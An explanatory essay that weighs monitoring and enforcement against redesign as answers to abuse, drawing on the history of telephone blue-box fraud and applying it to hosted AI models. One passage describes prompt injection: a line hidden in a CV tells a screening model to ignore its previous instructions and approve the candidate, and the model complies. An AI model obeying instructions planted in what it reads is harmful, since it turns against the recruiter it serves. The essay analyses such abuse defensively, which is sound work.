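# Monitoring and enforcement versus architectural redesign as responses to AI system abuse

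## What is the choice between policing abuse and redesigning a system?

Anyone who runs a system open to strangers, whether a telephone network or an AI model, has to deal with people who abuse it. Broadly, the operator can watch for abusers and act against them, or change the system so that the abuse stops working. Most operators do some of both, but they differ over how much of each to do and how long policing can substitute for redesign.

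Car theft illustrates the difference. Police circulate the details of stolen cars, look out for them, and arrest whoever is at the wheel. In 1961 West Germany also introduced regulations requiring an anti-theft device on every new car and most new motorcycles, and within a year on those already on the road. The manufacturers all chose a lock that keeps the steering from turning without the key, which works without anyone having to identify a thief. Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, a comparison of Germany, Britain and the United States, found that Germany had 20% fewer motor vehicle thefts in 1963 than in 1960, and that its theft rate per registered vehicle fell steadily for six years.

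### From the abuser to the design

Monitoring means recording and analysing how people use a system in order to find abuse. Enforcement is the action the operator then takes against the abuser, such as a warning, an account ban, a lawsuit or a referral to the police. Policing means monitoring and enforcement together. Hardening, such as filtering suspicious messages, makes abuse more difficult without removing its cause. Redesign (some writers prefer "architectural" or "structural" fix) changes how a system is built so that a whole class of abuse no longer works.

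These responses sit on a scale. At one end, a ban targets one abuser but leaves the system unchanged, so the next person can try the same thing. Monitoring belongs at that end too, because it identifies people to act against. Further along, hardening makes abuse more difficult for everyone, though persistent people still get through. At the far end, redesign removes whatever the abuse depended on.

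Web security has an unusually clean example of the far end. Many websites pass what visitors type to a database that takes its commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types text that the database then carries out as a command. The site's owner can log strange queries and block whoever sent them, which is policing, or filter out text that looks like a command, which is hardening. Or the site's programmers can use "parameterised queries", which keep the visitor's text separate from the commands. After that, as David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains, the database can never interpret the text as an instruction, whatever it contains. (David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes him without a surname.)

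Other cases are less clear, because where a measure falls on the scale can depend on the abuser. The steering lock came close to a redesign for joyriders but was only hardening for professional thieves. London police reported in 1971 that their own officers could overcome many of the British locks when they needed to move illegally parked cars. Over the following decades, a growing share of Britain's stolen cars was never recovered, which Webb reads as a sign that joyriding had shrunk while professional theft (or insurance fraud) had grown.

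A stopgap is a measure meant to limit harm until a redesign is ready. Outsiders often can't tell a stopgap from a permanent measure, because a ban or a filter works the same way whether or not anyone is building its replacement.

Telephone companies spent years in this position over toll fraud, in which people made long-distance calls without paying. Their networks used in-band signaling, which sent control signals over the same channel as the caller's voice, so callers could imitate the control tones with a device called a "blue box". The redesign was out-of-band signaling, which sends control signals over a separate channel that callers cannot reach.

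### How people use an AI model, and how it goes wrong

Most people use the leading AI models as a hosted service, where the model runs on computers that its developer controls or rents and customers reach it over the internet. A customer opens an account, sends a prompt (the text or image for the model to work on) and gets a response. Companies that build products on a model usually use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts automatically and in bulk. Because all of this traffic passes through the service, the developer can log which account sent what and when, and use those logs as the starting point for monitoring.

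Models increasingly work as agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal with little human oversight, using tools to browse the web, create files or send email. During a task, an agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write and has never seen.

To search traffic on this scale, developers rely on classifiers, which are models that label a request or a response, for example as a likely breach of the rules. A classifier counts as hardening if the developer uses the label to block the response, and as monitoring if the developer uses it to refer the account to an investigator.

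Developers also train the model itself to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a request worded to get around that training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, describes a game of cat and mouse in which developers need examples of a successful attack before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new ones. One crowd-sourced project collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. According to the report, the success rate of such attacks has been falling but remains fairly high, which is about what one would expect of hardening.

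All of this assumes that users reach the model through its developer, which isn't true of open-weight models. The weights are the numerical parameters that a model learns in training and that determine its output. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's involvement, so the developer has no accounts to ban or logs to read. Users can also undo the training that makes the model refuse requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so an abuser who switches from a hosted model to an open-weight one loses little capability.

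### Who the abuser is

"AI abuse" covers at least three situations, and they differ in who the abuser is and what the developer can do to that person.

The most familiar abuser is the account holder who misuses the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service, ran a chatbot as its flirtatious receptionist, and had the model translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. Targets then paid larger and larger sums to complete a series of "missions". In such a case, the abuser is a customer, the victim is someone else, and the evidence is in the prompts. Some of these customers even gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. OpenAI banned the accounts. Most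 jailbreaks also belong in this category, since the person who writes one usually holds the account.

An account holder can also abuse a model by copying it through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the practice becomes "adversarial" when the owner of the copied model forbids it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting over 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One target was protected reasoning, which a model produces before its answer and the developer withholds from users. Copying harms the developer first, although Anthropic argues that it also puts the public at risk because a copy is unlikely to keep the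 original's safeguards. The evidence is also different, because a single request for a careful data analysis is unremarkable, and the copying becomes apparent only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on that request.

In the remaining situation, the abuser has no account. In prompt injection, someone places text in material that an AI system reads, and the system treats that text as an instruction. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate, and the model does so. The system mixes data and commands, a flaw that Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares to the one in the old telephone network. The harm can be more serious if the model is an agent with access to email or payments.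 David C warns that the developer of such an agent should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

A ban cuts off the scammer, at least for a while, but cuts off the copier only if the developer finds the whole network of accounts. It does not affect the job applicant, who never had access. The only account in the developer's logs belongs to the recruiter, who is the victim.

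### Displacement, and what a count of bans leaves out

Even when a ban reaches the abuser, it may lead to displacement, in which abusers move to another account, method, product or target when the one they were using is closed off. The idea comes from criminology. Andresen (2010), in the encyclopedia entry *Displacement*, explains that displacement matters because society as a whole gains nothing if prevention only shifts crime to other places, times, methods or victims.

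Displacement is a problem for redesign as well as for policing whenever the redesign covers only part of what an abuser could target. British steering locks are a textbook case. Britain's voluntary agreement with car makers, unlike the German regulations, put the locks only in new cars, from 1970. In *Steering Column Locks and Car Theft*, Mayhew, Clarke and Hough (1980) found that new cars fell from 20.9% of thefts in a London sample in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973. Over the same years, Webb reports, the risk to older cars without the lock nearly doubled, and thefts of motor vehicles nationally rose by 42%. It is hard to know how many of those thefts would have happened anyway. Mayhew and colleagues concluded that owners would see real benefits only if the whole class of cars became secure at once.

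Displacement, in which crime shifts to other places or methods, isn't inevitable. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, cites a 2008 review by Guerette and Bowers of projects that tried to reduce opportunities for crime. Evaluators found displacement in 26% of the instances where they looked for it, and in 27% they found the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also fell in places or ways the project hadn't targeted. These figures may understate displacement online, since moving to a new account is usually much easier than moving to a new neighbourhood.

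The evidence from AI developers is thinner and comes from the companies themselves, but much of it suggests that abusers move elsewhere when they are blocked. Anthropic wrote of the resellers through which the copying labs reached Claude, "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place." OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that came back after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. It also describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports. These suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help, as part of a wider effort that also used AI models running on the operators' own machines.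 Criminologists use the term "malign" displacement, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing defines as any shift that makes matters worse. A move from a hosted model to an open-weight one might qualify, because no developer would then be monitoring what the abuser does.

Displacement is one reason to be careful with the count of banned accounts, the number that developers publish most readily. Anthropic reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025 in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), 1.45 million for the second half in its January 2026 update, and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 in its July 2026 update. The count rises if abuse grows, but also if detection improves or the company bans people for more things, so the nearly eightfold increase between the last two periods doesn't show how much more harm the company prevented. Anthropic's stated grounds for enforcement did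 widen between the first figure and the second, to include breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on where people may use its products. One abuser can also appear in the total thousands of times. A single reseller network in the copying case ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Some bans are also mistakes. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans.

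Social media companies faced this problem earlier. Facebook (2019), in *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?*, warned that its removal figures were "very skewed by simplistic attacks" that posed no real risk of harm. Its parent company, Meta, prefers to measure prevalence, the estimated share of all views on its platforms that were of rule-breaking content. Prevalence measures what moderators missed, so it is a closer guide to the remaining harm, although it assumes that harm rises in proportion to views. An AI developer would struggle to build an equivalent measure because most of the harm happens outside its platform. In the romance scam, the scammers' prompts suggested that they were taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI had no way to check.

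Anyone choosing between the two responses therefore needs to know when policing reduces harm rather than just moving it around, and when it delays a fix that the system needs. Such delay can be very harmful. According to David C, people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had dealt with the risk. Better defaults have since made the attack rare, but it took a decade of break-ins and leaked data to bring them in. Policing can only delay a fix that somebody knows how to build, however, and David C thinks prompt injection may never have one as complete as the parameterised query is for SQL injection.

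## How did telephone companies police signaling fraud?

American telephone companies found their first blue box in 1961, and for most of the next two decades they responded mainly by looking for the people who used the device. Most of these companies belonged to the Bell System, the group through which AT&T ran most US telephone service as a monopoly. The companies monitored in secret at first and did not start prosecuting routinely until the early 1970s.

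### How a caller could pass for the network

In the first half of the twentieth century, switchboard operators connected long-distance calls by hand. *Phreaking Politics in Modern America* (Bruggeman, 2026) describes how postwar traffic outgrew that method, and AT&T and its research arm, Bell Labs, replaced much of the work with automatic switching machines. These machines needed signals to route each call and to register when it had ended. The engineers chose in-band signaling, which sent coded audible tones over the same long-distance circuit as the voice. This saved money because the company didn't have to build a second set of lines for the signals.

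The telephone network was vulnerable because its switching machines responded to the pitch of a tone and could not check where the tone came from. The caller's voice travelled over the same circuit as the signaling tones, so a tone played into an ordinary telephone could have the same effect as one sent by an operator. A blue box was a small set of push buttons that produced the right tones. Its user usually entered the network by dialing a toll-free number, so the billing records showed a free call to an airline or a car rental firm when the user was talking to somebody else.

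AT&T had done little to keep the code secret. Bruggeman mentions an advertisement in *Popular Mechanics* that compared long-distance dialing to playing a tune, a publicity film that included the tones, and an article in Bell's own technical journal that nearly amounted to instructions. In NPR's 1973 radio documentary *Sorry, the Telephone Company You're Dialing Has Been Temporarily Disconnected*, Joseph Doherty, AT&T's director of corporate security, admitted that this openness had "come back to plague us".

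Secrecy would probably only have delayed the problem, though. The same programme featured Joe Engressia, a blind man who had noticed as a boy that his whistling cut off a recorded message, and who worked out much of the rest by experiment. He was an early "phone phreak", as hobbyists who explored the network called themselves. Many blue box users had no such curiosity. *Fun with Dick and Jane* (Gum and Oxford, 1978), an article in AT&T's company magazine, lists doctors, lawyers, housewives and gamblers among the people caught. Bookmakers also benefited because the billing records no longer showed whom they had called.

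### Greenstar

In the early 1960s AT&T did not know how many people were committing signaling fraud. To measure the fraud, Bell Labs developed a plan to use automatic test units, which the company attached to trunks (the circuits that carry calls between switching centres). Each unit compared the signals the company's switch generated with the sounds on the line to detect control tones from any other source. Greenstar, the secret programme based on this equipment, began in 1962.

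Phil Lapsley, an engineer who wrote *Exploding the Phone*, a history of the phone phreaks, explained Greenstar's purpose in a 2013 interview with The Verge, *Their only crime was curiosity*. AT&T wanted to know whether the fraud justified spending a billion dollars to fix the network. If only twenty people in the world knew the trick and seldom used it, such a repair would have been overkill. Greenstar was therefore partly a survey to help the company choose between policing and redesign.

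Greenstar tapped some 33 million calls and recorded 1.5 million of them, about one in 22, according to the summary of Lapsley's book reproduced in PhreakNet's *Phone Phreaking*. Machines did the scanning, and AT&T staff then listened to recordings to work out which calls were fraudulent. Gum and Oxford don't use the name Greenstar but are almost certainly describing the same equipment. They stress that the test units were "fully automatic" and don't mention the recordings.

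According to Lapsley, AT&T kept quiet about the scanning because people who knew about it might find a way around it, which would make the company's statistics worthless. The company stayed silent even while prosecutors were building cases on the results. Gum and Oxford credit the trial period with successful prosecutions of "major offenders", many of them linked to organised crime.

They also say that the trials revealed how widespread illegal calling was. That is hard to reconcile with Doherty's statement to NPR in 1973 that the fraud was "relatively small" in both the number of people and the amount of money. Both accounts come from AT&T and may reflect different years. But the company also had reasons to describe the problem differently on different occasions, because it wanted Congress to take blue boxes seriously and did not want the public to think that everyone had one.

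Congressional hearings made Greenstar public in 1975. The House Judiciary Committee's *Surveillance. Part 1* (1975) covers hearings on wiretapping and electronic eavesdropping, including the 18 February session before the subcommittee responsible for civil liberties. Most of the callers whose conversations AT&T scanned had presumably done nothing wrong, but William Caming, the company's attorney for privacy and fraud matters, had considered the programme carefully and decided that it was legal. When Lapsley interviewed him some three decades later, he talked about it openly and still thought the company had acted properly.

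Greenstar was separate from "service observing", in which AT&T employees listened in on calls to check the quality of the service, which had nothing to do with blue boxes. The two are easy to confuse, partly because their figures are close. Time's *The Girl from B.E.L.L* reported a complaint by Senator Edward Long that AT&T had monitored 36 million calls in 1965 alone. He was apparently referring to service observing. Greenstar monitored 33 million calls over the whole programme.

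### From warnings to prosecutions

Doherty told NPR in January 1973 that AT&T had at first been "somewhat overly lenient" with the blue box users it caught, usually giving them a warning and what he called a deterrent interview. By then, the company had made prosecution the rule.

Telephone companies relied mainly on the federal law against fraud by wire, which carried up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $1,000. Every state had a similar law. The federal statute applied to schemes to defraud and did not mention blue boxes, so owning or building one did not violate it. Prosecutors had to prove that the defendant had used one to avoid paying for a call.

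NPR estimated that police across the country made about 50 arrests for phone phreaking in 1972, 20 of which had led to convictions. Raids that September in cities including Chicago, Houston and Detroit led to 14 of those arrests, mostly of businessmen trying to cut their telephone bills. The best-known defendant that year was John Draper, who called himself Captain Crunch. A court fined him $1,000 and put him on five years' probation for making a free call to Australia, and the judge warned that he would go to jail if he did it again.

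Some phreaks argued that AT&T was spending more on prosecuting them than they had ever taken. Doherty conceded that this might be true, but thought the money well spent. He said that prosecuting half a dozen people within six months and publicising the cases might deter a hundred times as many. He admitted, however, that a security department can never compare what it spends with what it has prevented.

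### Las Vegas, 1973

The most detailed public account of how a case was put together comes from the Central Telephone Company of Nevada, a smaller company outside the Bell System. The National Wiretap Commission's *Surveillance* (1976) contains testimony from the commission's federal review of wiretapping law in the mid-1970s. Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991), an article in a surveillance newsletter, reprints excerpts on toll fraud. In them, Neil Beller, an attorney for the company, and Michael Simon, an FBI agent in Las Vegas, describe an investigation that ran from April to October 1973.

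Policing began with computer printouts of calls to toll-free numbers. Most such calls are short, so Beller's staff looked for unusually long ones. Beller pointed out that nobody talks to an airline's information office for half an hour. A call that long suggested that the caller had used the toll-free number as a way into the network.

A printout could raise suspicion but could not prove that anyone had used a blue box. So the company attached a recorder to the suspect's line. The recorder registered the signals on paper tape and showed whether a device was producing them. Meanwhile, the FBI served a grand jury subpoena for the customer's name and address. Agents then watched the house or apartment to make sure the customer existed, because several customers had signed up under false names. Simon rang the toll-free number himself to confirm what it was. He then put all of this in an affidavit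 and asked a magistrate for a search warrant.

The agents still did not go in. Federal law did not forbid possessing a box, so finding one in a drawer was weak evidence, and even the paper tape showed only that someone had used a device on that line. They waited nearby with the warrant until a telephone company technician reported that the box was in use. Simon relayed this by radio, and the agents entered at once, hoping to find the box beside the telephone and only one or two people who could have been using it. In one case the suspect had just put the box down to answer the door, leaving the telephone off the hook. He then called his lawyer in front of an agent and said, in Simon's paraphrase, that the agents had caught him with "one of them things".

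One suspect, a gambler named Frank Masterana, required a different method because he used public telephones. The FBI had already tapped his calls in other investigations, and he chose telephones from which he could watch the entrances for agents. It took several days of following him to learn which three or four exchanges he used. The telephone company could then connect its recorder to the right line and report within ten minutes whether he was using a device. Agents arrested him in a telephone booth on 15 October with two blue boxes, a large quantity of gambling records and more than $18,000 in cash.

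Over those six months, Beller's company gave the FBI about 32 telephone numbers. Simon reported five cases that led to indictments and seven more that the US Attorney declined to prosecute. In one of the seven, a man had built a box about two and a half feet long, which his wife used once a week to call her mother in Miami. Some searches turned up nothing. Five out of 32 overstates the yield of this kind of monitoring, because informants and earlier surveillance had supplied leads in some of the five cases.

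Among the defendants in the successful cases, one received three years' probation. Another was sentenced to five years but had to serve only the first 90 days, and a third, also sentenced to five years, was still appealing when Simon testified.

### Why it was hard to repeat elsewhere

Las Vegas in 1973 was a very favourable place for coordinated raids. Karl Berolzheimer, a lawyer for Central Telephone's parent company, told the commission that the city was compact and flat, with wide streets and low buildings. It was also a centre of gambling, which gave the FBI and prosecutors a reason to care. He doubted that anyone could coordinate such raids in a major metropolitan area. He was also unsure that the evidence would satisfy every court, since nobody had identified the callers by their voices.

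Simon, who had spent ten years in Chicago, agreed. The method depended on getting into a home within one to five minutes of the technician's report. He said this would be "almost impossible" in a high-rise, and that agents could not watch suspects across such a large area either.

AT&T had far more experience of the problem, and Caming, who also testified, agreed with all of this. He said the Bell companies had dealt with a thousand or so cases over the previous decade, and usually won when they caught someone in the act of using a box, or very nearly did. In most cases they did not. One nationwide investigation of people who made, sold and used the devices required 16 telephone companies to cooperate between December 1971 and September 1972. It led to 20 arrests and at least 14 convictions. Many of the users worked in busy offices, where agents could not practically watch who picked up the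 telephone.

Caming's other example was the financier Bernard Cornfeld, who lived in a California house with 90-odd rooms and a constant stream of visitors. The company had signs that somebody there was using a blue box but could not tell who. Investigators caught one of his secretaries by chance in January 1975. Even with two seized boxes and a short voice recording, they needed just over four more months to get Cornfeld himself indicted for 344 calls to Europe.

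The monitoring in these cases worked reasonably well, and the company could use a recorder to detect fraudulent signals on a line within minutes. Identifying the person using the line was harder and took subpoenas, stakeouts and rushing to the caller's location. The developer of a hosted AI model has a similar problem, because its logs identify an account but not the person behind it.

### The law the companies asked for

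The witnesses asked for a federal law that would make it a crime to manufacture, possess, sell, import or advertise a device for obtaining telephone service without paying, with the same five-year maximum penalty. The draft law covered anyone who intended to use the device that way or had reason to know that someone else would.

Under such a law, possession alone would have been enough, so agents in the Las Vegas raids would not have had to arrive during a call, and prosecutors would not have had to establish who had been on the line. It would also have made suppliers easier to go after. One man in Las Vegas was selling blue boxes, according to Simon, but the FBI never found one on him.

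Besides hardware, the draft also covered plans, instructions and "other information" for making or using a device, including their publication. It would have applied to the newsletters in which phreaks shared circuit diagrams, and perhaps to some of the journalism about them. The commission heard that this might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, but it ran out of time to discuss the point in detail.

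Thirty-five states had made simple possession illegal by 1978, and the Bell System was still campaigning for a federal equivalent that year, arguing that the fraud crossed state lines. Full Disclosure argued in 1991 that even a federal law would have achieved little. It would have made each case easier, but the authorities would still have had to investigate, prosecute and imprison people continually, with many thousands of users to get through. This judgment was made with hindsight, after the companies had closed the technical hole and the question had become moot, but the testimony supports it. If a compact city with willing agents and prosecutors produced five indictments in six months, a simpler offence might have doubled or tripled that figure without coming near the number of people involved.

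### What the arrests and losses show

Enforcement grew between 1972 and 1976. According to Gum and Oxford, police arrested 160 "box-ers" in 1976 and courts convicted 144 of them. The authorities also seized 168 blue boxes and 21 "black boxes", which let a household receive long-distance calls without the caller being charged. Compared with NPR's estimates for 1972, arrests had roughly tripled and the conviction rate had risen from 40% to 90%. The rise in the conviction rate is probably exaggerated, because some of the 1972 cases must still have been pending when NPR counted them. Gum and Oxford concluded that the countermeasures were "well on their way to becoming effective deterrents".

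That claim goes further than these numbers justify. A 90% conviction rate means that people who were caught had good reason to worry, but it doesn't measure how likely they were to be caught, which matters at least as much to someone deciding whether to buy a blue box. Bruggeman recounts that newspaper features in the mid-1970s suggested tens of thousands of Americans dabbled in phreaking. If the true figure was only 10,000, then 160 arrests would mean a risk of less than 2% a year. But nobody had a reliable count, and NPR had put the number of phreaks at several hundred in 1973. If there were so few, the same number of arrests would have been a serious threat.

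The trend is just as hard to interpret. After about three years of routine prosecution, the Los Angeles office of the FBI (1976) opened a file to coordinate information on an increase in phreaking. The increase could mean that the prosecutions weren't deterring people, that detection had improved, or that fraud would have risen even faster without the prosecutions. To tell which, someone would have needed repeated estimates of all fraudulent calls, including the ones that led to no arrest. Greenstar's random scanning came closest to providing them, which is perhaps the best argument AT&T could have made for the programme.

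Enforcement had mixed results against individual phreakers. Engressia stopped phreaking after his arrest, but he had been trying to get arrested, hoping the publicity would persuade a telephone company to hire him, and a small one near Memphis eventually did. Draper had a federal conviction and an explicit warning from a judge, but by 1978 he had pleaded guilty to toll fraud again, this time in Pennsylvania, where a court gave him three to six months in jail.

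Gum and Oxford put toll fraud of every kind at about $27 million in the previous year, but most of the losses AT&T could account for came from people who used invalid credit card numbers or charged calls to someone else's account. Provable losses from electronic devices were about $1 million a year, less than 4% of the total. Because that figure includes only provable losses, it rises when detection improves, as a count of banned accounts does. Gum and Oxford thought the true amount might be many times greater.

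How much of this was a loss is also debatable. An unnamed phreak interviewed in the same issue of the magazine said he made his calls late at night, when the lines would otherwise have been idle. His argument is reasonable for calls that nobody would have paid for, such as a call to hear the recorded weather in Tokyo. It is much weaker for the businessmen arrested in 1972, who were avoiding real phone bills.

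Doherty's theory of deterrence relied on publicity, which the Bell System provided as a matter of policy. Gum and Oxford name several actors whom police had arrested, and complain in the same article that "glamorous names" made the fraud look like fun and games. The unnamed phreak said that an unfriendly magazine article, which printed his telephone number and invited readers to bother him, brought him new friends and powerful connections. He had been "very tight-lipped" before his arrest, but afterwards he saw no reason to be, and he spread what he knew as widely as possible so that there would be less pressure on any one person. If he was telling the truth, his prosecution helped to create more phreaks, but this is only one man's account, and he was keen to improve his image.

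The telephone companies' clearest success came without an arrest. *Captain Crunch’s secrets, or beating the phone system*, a 1978 newspaper report, describes three people in New York who used blue boxes to sell long-distance calls to poor people. They claimed to offer a discount but charged more than the normal rate. The telephone company detected the calls and billed the customers, more than 300 of them, which frightened the sellers into stopping. This ended the business without anyone having to rush to an apartment on a technician's report, but the customers had now paid twice. The sellers got away, and the report doesn't rule out that they started again elsewhere.

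New York Telephone had installed some of the latest detection equipment in the summer of 1977 and had since collected about 35 blue boxes, but other parts of the national network still had no such monitoring, and blue box users could have gone there instead. Even where monitoring existed, anyone who used pay phones and kept calls short was hard to catch. The same report projected that much of the country would have a separate path for call signals by 1981, which would make it unnecessary to catch blue box users.

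## Why did redesigning telephone signaling take so long, and what did it fix?

Bell engineers tried sending call signals on a separate path in 1922, long before anyone built a blue box. The trial covered 240 trunks between New York and Philadelphia, with one telegraph circuit carrying the signals for every 30 trunks. The equipment was mechanical and expensive to maintain, and few routes were busy enough to pay for it, so the company mostly used tones instead. It didn't begin replacing them across the long-distance network until May 1976, fifteen years after it found its first blue box.

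Bell called the replacement common channel interoffice signaling (CCIS). Ritchie and Menard (1978) introduced it in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, a paper in a special issue of the company's technical journal. In the same issue, several colleagues explained its history, how it worked and the plan for installing it.

### One call under each design

The first two switches that Bell linked in this way were in Chicago and Madison, Wisconsin. Under the old design, the Chicago switch began a call to Madison by choosing an idle trunk. A steady tone marked the trunk as idle, and the switch claimed the trunk by removing the tone. It then sent each digit of the called number as a pair of tones from a set of six. When the caller hung up, the idle tone returned and the Madison switch released the line.

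A blue box user imitated the idle tone without hanging up. The distant switch cleared the call and waited for a new one, but the caller's local exchange kept the line open because it had received no sign that the call was over (Flory, 1990, *The great blue box phone frauds*).

Under CCIS, the computers that control the two switches exchange messages over a separate data link:

1. The Chicago switch picks a free trunk and sends a message over the data link with the trunk's identity, routing information and the called number.
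2. It also puts a test tone on the trunk, which the Madison switch loops back. In the old design the signaling tones had themselves proved that the trunk worked, so the new one needs a separate check. If the tone comes back at the right strength, the Chicago switch removes it and confirms this over the data link.
3. The Madison switch sends back a message that the number is complete. The caller hears ringing over the trunk, but this sound controls nothing.
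4. When somebody answers, the Madison switch sends an "answer" message, and the Chicago switch starts charging for the call.
5. When the caller hangs up, the Chicago switch sends a "disconnect" message, and the Madison switch confirms that the trunk is ready for another call.

With CCIS, a caller can still play any tone into the telephone, but it has no effect on the network. In the journal's article on the history and design of CCIS, Dahlbom and Ryan concluded that fraudulent manipulation of the network "is eliminated in an all CCIS environment". The word "all" matters because any trunk that still used tones was as vulnerable as before.

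The messages were very short, made up of 28-bit units with 20 bits for information and 8 for detecting errors. Thirteen bits identified the trunk, enough to distinguish 8,192 trunks, and the message that set up a call to a ten-digit number usually took four units. One data link could therefore carry the signals for 1,500 trunks. But a broken link could affect all 1,500, whereas a fault in the old tone equipment might disable just one. Bell gave each switch two links, either of which could carry the full load, and aimed for no more than one interruption of over two minutes every ten years.

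### From Chicago to Wawina

Bell Labs returned to the idea of a common signaling channel in the early 1960s. The CCITT, the international body that set telephone standards, began studying a very similar system in 1964. It approved a specification in 1968 and, after trials with eleven telephone administrations and companies, the final version in 1972. CCIS was the American adaptation of this system.

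After the Chicago and Madison link, Bell converted 27 existing switches to CCIS in 1977 and installed eight new ones with it built in. It planned to put CCIS on about 80% of the trunks between long-distance switches by 1985. *Stored Program Controlled Network*, a later Bell paper, records that two more models of electronic switch joined in 1978 and 1979. Signaling System No. 7 (SS7), the next-generation international standard, dates from the 1980s. It kept the separate signaling path and eventually spread to most of the world's telephone networks.

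The old equipment took much longer to disappear. John Therrien, an inventor in Ontario, patented a device for stopping blue boxes as late as 1989. According to *Cutovers to ESS*, a post on a telecommunications forum, the last public exchange in the United States and Canada to use one early type of electromechanical switch was probably in Nantes, Quebec, where the local company replaced the switch in June 2002.

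The last tone-controlled trunks of this kind in the continental United States seem to have been in Wawina, Minnesota, whose telephone company had fewer than 40 customers. Telephone World's *Wawina, MN Telephone Sounds*, a page on a hobbyist site, dates their replacement to 15 June 2006. By then a blue box was of little use even there, because it could reach only numbers on the same exchange.

### Reasons for the delay

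According to Flory, the Bell System rejected common channel signaling in the 1950s as too costly and too difficult to implement. Both objections were reasonable at the time, but one explains the full delay better than the other.

The redesign took so long mostly because the switches lacked computers. AT&T's *Notes on the Network* (1980) defines common-channel interoffice signaling (CCIS) as signaling between "processor-equipped" switches, and most long-distance switches of the 1950s were electromechanical. Even in the mid-1970s, some of the models that carried much of Bell's long-distance traffic had no processor, and the planners did not consider it practical to convert them.

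Electromechanical switches still allowed a more limited redesign, which engineers considered in the early 1960s. It would have moved the signals that start and end a call to a shared channel but left the called number on the trunk. This would probably have stopped the usual blue box call, which depended on imitating the signal that a call had ended. Bell chose a more ambitious version because it expected electronic switches to take over and wanted a system fast and flexible enough for them. The flaw remained while the company waited for that better redesign.

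The size of the network then slowed the installation. A trunk could use CCIS only if the switches at both ends had it, so the first conversions brought few trunks into the system. If trunks ran evenly between all switches, converting a tenth of the switches would allow only about a hundredth of the trunks to use CCIS, and converting half would allow a quarter. Manufacturing capacity, installation work and a shortage of capital limited Bell to about 30 conversions a year.

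Cost is harder to assess because nobody seems to have published a proper estimate. Phil Lapsley's figure of a billion dollars is a round number from an interview some fifty years later. Bohacek, Kalro and Tomko, who wrote the journal's article on planning the installation, discuss the economics without giving a total. But they expected CCIS to save money overall, with savings far outweighing costs from about 1980, because its trunk circuits were cheaper and most trunks would no longer need tone equipment at each end. In many cases it was worth converting a switch that Bell intended to replace two or three years later. Cost therefore helps to explain why Bell did not act in the 1950s and 1960s, but by the mid-1970s the expected savings were a reason to go ahead.

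AT&T's known losses gave it little reason to hurry. Its toll revenue in 1977 was about $18 billion, according to *Captain Crunch’s secrets, or beating the phone system*, so the $27 million it knew it had lost to all kinds of toll fraud was 0.15% of that revenue. The losses it could prove were due to blue boxes and similar devices were far smaller. AT&T feared that losses would "explode" if it stopped pursuing offenders, but that was as much a reason to employ security staff as to install new switches.

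### How far fraud drove the change

Ritchie and Menard list four weaknesses of tone signaling: it was slow, could carry few kinds of signal, was vulnerable to interference, and was expensive. They mention fraud in half a sentence, as part of the point about interference.

They and their colleagues write much more about speed and new services. With tones and electromechanical switches, the most common kind of long-distance call took about 10 seconds to connect. CCIS and electronic switches would cut that to one or two seconds, and most of the improvement came from the signaling. The data link could also carry information that the old system had no signal for. For example, a switch could pass on the caller's number, so that the person being called could have certain callers ring differently. It could also check a credit card call against a database without an operator.

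The method for deciding which switches to convert first is more revealing than the list of benefits. In 1973 planners wrote an algorithm that chose the switches for each year so as to maximise

Σ pₜxₜ

where pₜ is the number of trunks in group t, and xₜ is 1 if that group uses CCIS and 0 if it doesn't. A group could count only if both of its switches had CCIS, and the number of conversions could not exceed the annual limit. The planners had first tried to maximise savings on equipment, but this favoured small, growing offices and would have left few trunks connected. They preferred to connect as many trunks as possible because the new services depended on it. The formula has no term for fraud, so a route full of blue box calls had no priority over an equally large route without any.

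International engineers had similar priorities. By 1964, three years after the first blue box turned up, the CCITT had standardised another in-band system, which telephone companies went on to use on all the undersea cables. Some members doubted it would be adequate for the future, but the main reservations that Dahlbom and Ryan report concern delays and the limited range of signals, not fraud.

Bell's engineers may have cared more about fraud than they were willing to print. The company had already published too much about its control tones in the same journal, and openly discussing how to exploit them would have been unwise. Such discretion does not as easily explain which switches the company chose to convert. Fraud probably strengthened the case for CCIS, but the speed, savings and new services seem to have been sufficient reasons on their own, so blue box users might have lost their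 free calls at about the same time even if AT&T had not known about them.

### The phreak who said there was a cheaper fix

The unnamed phreak whom Bell's magazine interviewed in 1978 thought AT&T could have stopped most of the fraud without waiting for a new network. In the interview, which accompanied Gum and Oxford's article, he said the company already had equipment that could make 95 to 98% of blue boxes useless, and that it would cost much less than "so many security people". He said only "diehards" who really hated the company would then continue.

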